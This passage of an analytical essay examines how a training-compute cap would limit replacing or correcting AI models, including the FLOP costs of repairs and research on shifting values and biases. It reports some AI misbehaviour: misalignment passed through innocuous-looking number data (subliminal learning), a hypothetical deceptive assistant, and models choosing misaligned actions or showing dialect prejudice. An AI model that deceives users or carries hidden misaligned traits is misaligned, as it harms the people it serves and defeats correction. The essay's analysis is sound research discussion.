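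Better data might be an exception, depending on how the ban defined research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from improved datasets at up to threefold, though they consider the figure very uncertain. A one-off threefold gain would shorten the wait considerably, but it would only reduce the shortfall from a hundredfold to about thirty-threefold.

The expert panels that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could produce the same freeze without banning any research. If a panel divided the cap by g every year, the cap would fall at the same rate as the compute needed to match the old model, so the ratio between them would stay constant.

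According to backslashN, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. All capped developers would then have the best methods, so they would replace old models faster. But anyone with a hidden cluster would get the methods too, and a commenter on the same thread concludes that such a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped.

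Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI among the downsides of their proposal, and accept them because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who shares that view will accept a few decades of flawed chatbots in exchange for the protection. But the freeze results from the treaty working as intended, so better drafting could not remove it without giving up some of that protection. Improvements would therefore have to come from correcting the old models.

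### Replacement under a limit on pretraining loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer wouldn't have to wait to replace an old model, because the cap doesn't limit the compute used to match that model's loss. The first replacement would take about as much compute as the original if the developer used the same methods. After two years in which training became three times as efficient each year, it would take a ninth as much. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer could aim to match the old model's strength with some confidence.

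However, models with equal loss can differ in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A developer replacing a model would have to repeat the post-training as well as the pretraining. Kaplan worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. The replacement could then have defects that the old model did not.

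Outsiders can't yet tell how much compute it would take to train such a replacement. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. That plot would show directly how much less compute it now takes to reach a given loss.

Larsen and colleagues worry that a loss limit would leave researchers free to keep improving their methods. Companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not fully use, and this unused progress would accumulate. Someone might steal it, or a company might break the limit and use it to advance suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a limit that also restricted research into pretraining algorithms.

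If algorithmic research were also banned, a company's ability to replace an existing model would depend on the type of cap. Under a loss limit, a new model would remain about as expensive as the original, but a company with a badly compromised model could still decide to pay for one. Under a low FLOP limit, the company would have no lawful way to build an equally capable model without an exemption.

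### Learning from the old model

Distillation is a faster way to build a replacement, but the catch-up formula leaves it out. A developer has an old model, the teacher, write a large number of answers and trains a new model, the student, to imitate them. The student can reach a given level with less training of its own because it benefits from the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate of g because the student's FLOP count doesn't include the compute used for the teacher.

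Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, all of it inference, which the proposed caps do not limit. Training a student model with 20 billion active parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the MIRI limit for a new model. A student that small would probably not match its teacher at everything, but it might be good enough for the jobs that most customers give it.

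But a new model that copies the old model's skills is a poor replacement if it also copies the old model's faults. If the teacher consistently puts career ahead of family duty when people ask about ageing parents, the student will learn to do the same from its answers. The developer can filter out answers that show an unwanted leaning, which works as long as the leaning is visible in the text.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through text that shows no visible sign of it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers in a fixed format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more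 than 60%.

They got a more worrying result with a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which tends to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher also wrote nothing but numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did less than 1% of the time.

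The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model. A student built on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did not pick up a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's preferences from its numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified case: if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. The same weights affect both the numbers a model writes and its preference for owls, so a student that adjusts them to copy the numbers also drifts towards the teacher's other traits. A student with different weights would learn the same numbers through different changes to its weights.

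This is fairly reassuring for models trained from scratch. They start from their own random weights, so the old model's hidden traits should mostly not transfer, and the developer can concentrate on filtering out the visible ones. The danger is greater when a developer reuses the old base model to save compute. For example, a company might find that its assistant deceives users and go back to the base model from before post-training. To recover the assistant's skills quickly, it might then train the base on the deceptive assistant's best answers, after checking that each one is honest. Because both models share a base, the deception may still transfer through features of the answers that the checks miss. A low cap would make reusing the old base attractive, since nobody could train a new one of the same strength.

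Microsoft AI did not distill from other companies' models when it built MAI-Thinking-1. Its stated reasons concern later progress more than inherited values. The company grants that models acquire abilities faster by imitation, but holds that what a model gains this way "lacks the steerability and robustness" needed for long runs of further improvement. It presents this claim as a design principle, not an experimental result. If the claim is true, a distilled replacement would also be harder to correct once it was in service.

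Training a model without a teacher model takes a lot of compute. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on about 33.5 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the MIRI limit. Microsoft describes the model as competitive with Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. If training efficiency triples each year, a capped developer could train a model as capable as MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch after about 1.8 years.

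Microsoft also used no AI-written text in pretraining and tried to remove it from the web pages and other sources it collected. Removing it would get harder with each year of a cap, because the old models would keep writing much of what appears online. A developer that trained a model from scratch in the tenth year of a cap would unintentionally distill the old models to some extent, unless it could still tell which pages they had written.

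## How much compute it takes to correct a model

If developers can't replace an old model, they have to repair it, and most repairs take a tiny fraction of the compute that the original training took. Editing a single fact takes the least, and retraining the whole model takes the most. A repair that takes little compute can still fail, for example by hiding a defect instead of removing it.

The rule of thumb for pretraining compute, six operations per active parameter per token, also applies to further training. Multiplying six by a model's active parameter count and the number of tokens used to correct it therefore gives an estimate of the compute the correction took.

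### Edits, examples and preferences

Suppose a model still names a head of government who has left office. An engineer can find the weights that most affect the answer, usually in one or a few layers, and adjust them until the model gives the new name. This requires only the corrected fact, worded in a few different ways. If the edit processes 10,000 tokens in a model with 37 billion active parameters, it takes 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The same model uses about that much to write thirty answers of 1,000 tokens each. A million such edits would take only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, though that many would probably interfere with each other.

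Fine-tuning on example answers usually shifts all the weights slightly. The best public figures on the compute this takes are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the chip time for every stage of Olmo 3's training. Teaching the 32-billion-parameter version to follow instructions took about 1.7 billion tokens, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 647 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). That is about $1,300 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate used in the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). An earlier round of fine-tuning, which taught the model to reason at length, took 22 billion tokens and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

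A narrow correction may need far less data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team in Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro to improve at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Some continued pretraining and about 10,000 examples raised its average score from 70% to 77%. If the examples averaged 4,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team had not built the model, so an organisation with the hardware can retrain even a very large open-weight model that someone else developed.

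Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the weights from drifting too far. This stage took 661 GPU-hours for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B. Even if the chips had run as fast as in pretraining, the stage would have used only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

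### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and a grader scores them, so it takes compute to generate and grade the attempts as well as to train the model on them.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate attempts, score them with a reference copy of the model, and update the weights. These steps take roughly two, two and six operations per active parameter and token, for a total of ten, compared with six for the update alone. Discarded attempts add to the compute. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, discards a task if every attempt at it succeeded or every attempt failed, because those results don't show which behaviour to strengthen. A developer who discarded three of every four attempts would use eight operations per active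 parameter on generation for each token that reached training, more than the six used to update the weights. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the grader can use most of the compute when it has to run slow programs or large test suites.

In chip time, the difference is much bigger. A model writes its attempts one token at a time, and a few very long ones can delay the rest. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B, the chips that generated attempts ran for 68,500 GPU-hours, and the training chips ran for 27,400. The training chips were idle about three-quarters of the time. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Morrison and colleagues calculate that generating them used 87% of the energy in this version's own post-training.

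During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 trained on 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts. Assuming it generated no others, generating and training on these attempts took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of its pretraining compute. Yet this stage took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore uses up a developer's budget much faster than it uses up a FLOP allowance.

Xiaomi ran a much larger version of this training in 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its biggest model at $2.6 million, with 44% spent on generating attempts, 44% on training and 13% on grading. The model has 42 billion active parameters and trained on about 3 billion tokens per step, so generation and training took roughly 10²¹ FLOP per step. The report charts 30 steps, which would come to 3 × 10²² FLOP, excluding grading and any discarded attempts. Over the whole run,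 the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58 to 73, so a cap that allowed a correction of this size would also allow a substantial upgrade.

The share of compute that goes to post-training has risen quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that all post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for 17% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, including experiments. All these figures come from developers who publish their models' weights, and the share at closed companies may differ.

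Ten percent of DeepSeek-V3's original compute is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times what the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows for one run on an existing model. However, DeepSeek split the work into several runs, each of which might have fit under the limit. It trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their answers to train the final model.

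### What 10²³ FLOP pays for

DeepSeek-V3 makes a convenient example because so much about it is public. It has 37 billion active parameters, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar figure of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with its own formulas. Each further token of training takes 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 450 billion tokens, or 3% of the original compute. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that speed, the largest repair the treaty allows would take less than two days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips and cost about $160,000.

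The same allowance covers much less training for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. This is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Each token of further training takes 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, so 10²³ FLOP covers only 41 billion tokens. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the model's original training time as 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times DeepSeek-V3's. If the chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as DeepSeek-V3's, the original training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the allowance is 0.3% of that.

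For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens. Xiaomi's largest model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had 30 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining FLOP | Tokens that 10²³ FLOP buys | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 450 billion | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 400 billion | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 340 billion | 1% |
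| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 41 billion | 0.3% |

For most repairs, the number of tokens matters more than the percentage, because a developer needs enough examples to show the model what to do differently. Even Llama's 41 billion tokens are 24 times what Olmo 3 32B needed to learn to follow instructions. Such a small percentage is more of a problem when the repair has to cover everything the model knows.

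### Bringing old knowledge up to date

A model learns nothing about the world after its developer stops collecting training data. Web search can supply recent facts without training, but the knowledge in the weights becomes more outdated over time. Developers can update it with continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict new text as it did in its original training. Any of its weights may change in the process.

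In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this ageing happens. They used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first snapshot, updated it on each later one in turn, and tested every version on text from all the periods.

Model versions were worse at predicting text from after their last update than text from the same month as the update. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, was about 17% higher on average, after an adjustment for how hard each month's text is to predict. The gap was about 10% for news, under 5% for Wikipedia pages and 19% for the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library. Answers to mathematics questions showed no such gap. A model used for a decade without updates would probably become outdated as a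 programming assistant long before it did as a maths tutor.

The alternative to updating a model is to retrain from scratch periodically. Li and colleagues compared their updated models with seven models trained from scratch, one roughly every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The best updating method did about as well on general web text with 440 billion tokens, which is 2.6 times less compute, and it also produced a new version for every snapshot.

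Updating a model can make it forget what it learned earlier. When updates used only new text, the model's perplexity on older snapshots ended up about 9% higher than that of a model trained on all periods together. Mixing in old text, a technique called replay, shrank the gap to under 1% when half of each update came from earlier snapshots.

Replay made the model worse at PyTorch, however, because many of the old pages came from before the library existed. No updating method beat periodic retraining on every test. Replay also requires the old text, which the original developer should still have. Someone who has only downloaded the weights would have to use public web archives instead.

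These experiments give a rough idea of how much compute it would take to update a large model. Each snapshot's update in the 440-billion-token runs used about 2.9 billion tokens, or 2.7% of the initial pretraining. The same proportion for DeepSeek-V3 would be 390 billion tokens, which would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the treaty's limit for one run. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would take nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, almost ten times the limit. But the amount of news on the web doesn't depend on a model's size, so a large model might need proportionally less new text than this.

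After refreshing the base model, a developer has to repeat the post-training that turns it into an assistant. To make V3.2, DeepSeek started from a base version of its predecessor, continued pretraining it on 944 billion tokens and then repeated the post-training. It did this so the model could handle long documents with less compute, not to add knowledge. With 37 billion active parameters, the continued pretraining alone took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the treaty's limit. The resulting model performed about as well as the one it replaced, so changes this extensive need not damage a model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every DeepSeek model between V3 and V4 used the original V3 design, so the company relied on that design for more than a year.

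### Which repairs fit under each limit

Here is how typical repairs compare with the draft treaty's three thresholds (10²² FLOP for runs that need no approval, 10²³ for further training and 10²⁴ for new models):

| Repair | Example | Approximate FLOP | Smallest limit it fits under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one fact | 10,000 tokens, 37 billion active parameters | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10²² |
| Fine-tuning | Olmo 3 32B, following instructions | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²² |
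| Preference training | Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | under 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 5 × 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 30 steps | 3 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| Continued pretraining | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Full retraining | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | none |

The treaty allows up to 10²⁴ FLOP only for new models, so a developer who wanted to do as much continued pretraining as DeepSeek did would need an exemption or several runs. A rule that allowed 10²⁴ FLOP for existing models too would permit every repair in the table except full retraining. Even Olmo 3 32B, which is small by 2026 standards, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain.

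Most of the models in these examples have between 32 and 42 billion active parameters, and the compute needed rises in proportion to that number. Llama 3.1 405B has about thirteen times as many as Olmo 3 32B, so the same reinforcement learning would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty allows this only with the inspectors' approval. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the size of their models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the models that people use most.

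The table also leaves out failed attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as a cycle in which developers apply a technique, test the model and try again until it meets their specifications. For Olmo 3, experiments and discarded runs made up 93% of the GPU-hours for fine-tuning, 97% for preference training and about 92% for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* explains that the theory of post-training is still too weak to predict good settings, so the team had to search for them. At one point the team tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

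A developer with a well-tested procedure would waste less compute on trial runs, but a new kind of repair could easily take ten times the compute of its final run. A per-run limit applies to each trial separately, so only a cumulative limit would count this overhead. If the trials used FLOP in the same proportion as GPU-hours, including them would raise the total for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning from 5 × 10²¹ to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and a developer with a lifetime allowance of 10²³ FLOP could do it only once.

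## Changing a model's values and biases after pretraining

Most developers have enough compute to change a model's values. Fine-tuning on example answers usually fits under every limit in the draft treaty, and it can shift a model's answers about immigration or abortion. But the change may be shallow, since some biases remain after fine-tuning and later training for an unrelated purpose can undo the change.

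### Where a model's values come from

A model picks up its first values from pretraining text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) notes that the web contains mocking imitations of African American English. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to connect the dialect with the mockery. Cleaning the data can make this worse. Research reviewed in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that developers' filters remove a disproportionate share of genuine writing in the dialect.

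Post-training gives a model the leanings of whoever writes the example answers and rates its attempts, including leanings nobody meant to teach. Alpaca, for example, is a popular set of AI-written examples meant to teach models to follow instructions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sampled its answers on contested topics such as immigration and found that 67% took a supportive stance. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the sampled answers were neutral. A developer who chooses between the two datasets for their general quality therefore also affects how opinionated the model will be.

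Developers also train their models to follow written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Training on a revised rule can change a model's behaviour well beyond the rule's subject. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) collects 66 values from such documents and measures how fine-tuning a model on one of them changes its behaviour on the others. The model's internal activity while it applied a value predicted these side effects much better than the value's written description did. A company that rewrites one rule therefore can't tell what else will change just by reading the new version. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, which spread from the rewards for one optional personality, was a harmless example of such a side effect.

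### What a test of values measures

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average stance of its answers:

value on topic T = average of [P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)] over questions about T and sampled answers

The test has 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. A model that averages 0.2 for support, 0.1 for opposition and 0.7 for neutral on immigration is mostly neutral and leans slightly in favour. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

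This kind of test measures the opinions a model expresses in short answers. It doesn't show what the model would do if an agency used it to sort visa applications, and it relies on what GPT-4o treats as neutral.

Answers also vary from one run to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to match emojis to tweets, five times each, at a low randomness setting. The answers were inconsistent on more than half of the tweets. Picking an emoji is a poor stand-in for a moral judgement, but the result is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from one answer to one question.

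In their main study, Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country. The survey may partly measure a model's prediction of how a polite assistant would answer. Even so, a user who switches from one company's model to another's may not get a very different set of values.

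Post-training seems to cause some of this distance from people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every pair tested. The gap between the two has grown across generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family.

### How far post-training moves a model's values

Bhatia and colleagues tracked values through post-training in four open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples changed the models' values quickly. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, the neutral share of its stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training.

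They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO, which are all kinds of preference training. PPO is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. SimPO, unlike DPO, doesn't use a reference copy of the starting model, and it nearly stops adjusting the model once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

The researchers found that training on two standard datasets changed the models' values little, and they suspected that the paired answers were too alike. The better answer was often just longer or more polite. So they wrote pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained the models to prefer the supportive one. The table shows results for immigration.

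| Training | Data | Shift in stance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | WildChat | neutral +38 |
| Fine-tuning | Alpaca | support +15 |
| PPO | standard pairs | support +11 |
| DPO | standard pairs | support +2 |
| SimPO | standard pairs | support +18 |
| PPO | opposing pairs | support 0 |
| DPO | opposing pairs | support +53 |
| SimPO | opposing pairs | support +15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning sets a model's values and that standard preference training rarely changes them. The claim about fine-tuning is well supported, but the one about preference training is a bit too strong, since SimPO with standard pairs moved support for climate action by 27 points. Their explanation also fits only DPO, which changed values far more when the responses in each pair expressed opposing values. PPO and SimPO changed values no more with opposing pairs than with standard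 ones.

The practical lesson for someone repairing an old model is to write good examples and use preference pairs that clearly differ on the value in question. DPO was also better at strengthening a stance the model already had than at reversing one. When the researchers swapped the labels to train the model to oppose immigration, its stance moved only part of the way.

Some changes need no training. Zhang and colleagues recommend diagnosing each value first and using the mildest intervention that works. They change the more flexible values with a prompt, which no proposed cap would restrict, and update the model's weights only for values that keep returning despite instructions.

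### The prejudice that human feedback left in place

Hofmann and colleagues showed that a model can pass the usual tests for racism and still be prejudiced. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the matching text began "I am so happy". Nothing in the prompt mentioned race, so any difference in the answers to such a pair came from the dialect.

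The models associated the dialect with words like "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. For first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect speakers to death rather than life in prison, compared with 22.8% of the others.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see whether post-training helped. They scored the adjectives each model linked to African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average score rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt hinted at the group only through dialect, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Human feedback had taught the model to avoid open insults but had barely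 changed the hidden association. Larger models were also more prejudiced against the dialect than smaller ones, even though they understood it better.

Newer models show this prejudice too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps between the dialects were small or moderate. When they saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants, DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by 52% on average. Naming the dialect made the side-by-side ratings of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model even more biased, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found. So even the open prejudice that post-training was supposed to have removed can return when the task changes.

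*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found the same kind of prejudice in all ten open-weight models it tested on housing decisions. The models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to worse adjectives for tenants, neighbours and roommates, and Pidgin got the worst adjectives. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English when the models judged tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so real Nigerian writing might produce somewhat different results. Neither of these 2026 studies covers that year's strongest closed models.

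Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated the tweets separately, the gap narrowed on about half of the traits and widened on others. (The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved.) When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight, though mostly by small amounts. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than the fine-tuning, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

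This was one attempt on a small model, with training data that contained only separate ratings. Adding side-by-side examples might well have helped. Still, the result suggests that a developer who fixes a bias in one task should test for it in other tasks before saying it's gone.

### How further training brings old behaviour back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. The stiff spring is the huge pretraining dataset and the soft one is the small dataset used for alignment. If someone pulls on the pair, by training the model on something else, the soft spring stretches much further. In their theory:

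change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data is 5,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little unrelated training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 5,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes the model learned all the datasets at once, but developers train on one after another, so the ratio is at best a rough guide.

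The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to dangerous questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad examples. The models that had seen the most good examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others', an effect the researchers call rebound. After the initial drop the decline slowed, which the researchers interpreted as the model getting close to its pretrained state. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

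A second experiment tested whether models resist alignment in the first place. The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers was easier in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only slightly, with training losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 in one case.

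More training on good examples doesn't seem to prevent rebound. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models quickly returned to their starting performance no matter how long the first round of fine-tuning lasted.

None of this happens to a model that nobody retrains, however many conversations it has. Under a long cap, the danger comes from retraining the model to fix other problems. A company that removes a bias in the second year and adds new programming knowledge in the third may bring the bias back without noticing. People who download open weights and fine-tune them can also bring it back.

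The company can at least check for this, and it may be able to limit the damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces the reversion mainly to training examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have written. The company could remove those examples from each new dataset, although some of them may teach the model something new.

### Intervening in pretraining

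If later training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining, putting the right values in the pretraining data makes sense. Researchers have tried this on small models with good results, but not all of those results apply to values.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, all of the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on unrelated school mathematics problems. After that, the model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the model with the full set of pretraining changes.

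Training only on the safest pages made the model worse than the standard one, with a compliance rate of 43.8%. Rewriting unsafe pages to explain the harm reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20%. The rest of the gain came from a special tag that marked unsafe passages during pretraining. A model trained with the tag only during fine-tuning still complied about 30% of the time.

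O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had much more success with filtering, but they were removing knowledge. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without text about dangerous biology. The models stayed largely ignorant of the subject through 10,000 steps of training on it, over ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards had lasted. Those safeguards failed even when the researchers trained a safeguarded model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

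In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues are sceptical about filtering as a way to change behaviour. They tested some of the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, which a developer can remove. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on precise facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. If they are right, a developer who wanted to change a model's values would have to add training material.

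*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested adding material to the pretraining data as well as filtering it. The models, also with 6.9 billion parameters, answered questions about what an AI assistant should do in situations such as designing its own successor. A normally pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well, about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The added documents also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, though the researchers had written no documents for those questions.

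Much of the difference survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the normal model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. Safety examples about AI systems seeking power might have closed some of the gap, but those used in post-training dealt mostly with toxic content and misuse by users. The researchers also used no reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training at the leading companies.

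For a training cap, the most useful result in Tice and colleagues' paper is that adding synthetic documents after pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The researchers continued pretraining a finished base model on one billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. Both methods lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

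So a cap on fresh pretraining might not rule out this remedy. One billion tokens was about 0.18% of the tokens the model had already been trained on. The same share for DeepSeek-V3 would be 27 billion tokens and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the MIRI treaty would allow without approval. For Llama 3.1 405B it would be about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would allow with the inspectors' approval. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP it would be 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the treaty's limit for one run. Larger models may need a smaller or larger share, but nobody has tested this at the frontier.

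The developer would then have to repeat the post-training, since Tice and colleagues added the documents before that stage. This is an obstacle for anyone who has the finished assistant but not its base model. It's also unclear whether the effects of documents added late would last as well as those of documents added throughout if the developer kept retraining the model for years.

The lasting method in *Deep Ignorance* for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works because the model never trains on text containing it, so a developer has to train a new model from scratch. A low compute cap therefore rules out the better remedy for unwanted knowledge, but probably not for unwanted values. It's hard to say whether a cap rules out the better remedy for dialect prejudice, because none of the three pretraining studies measured that prejudice.

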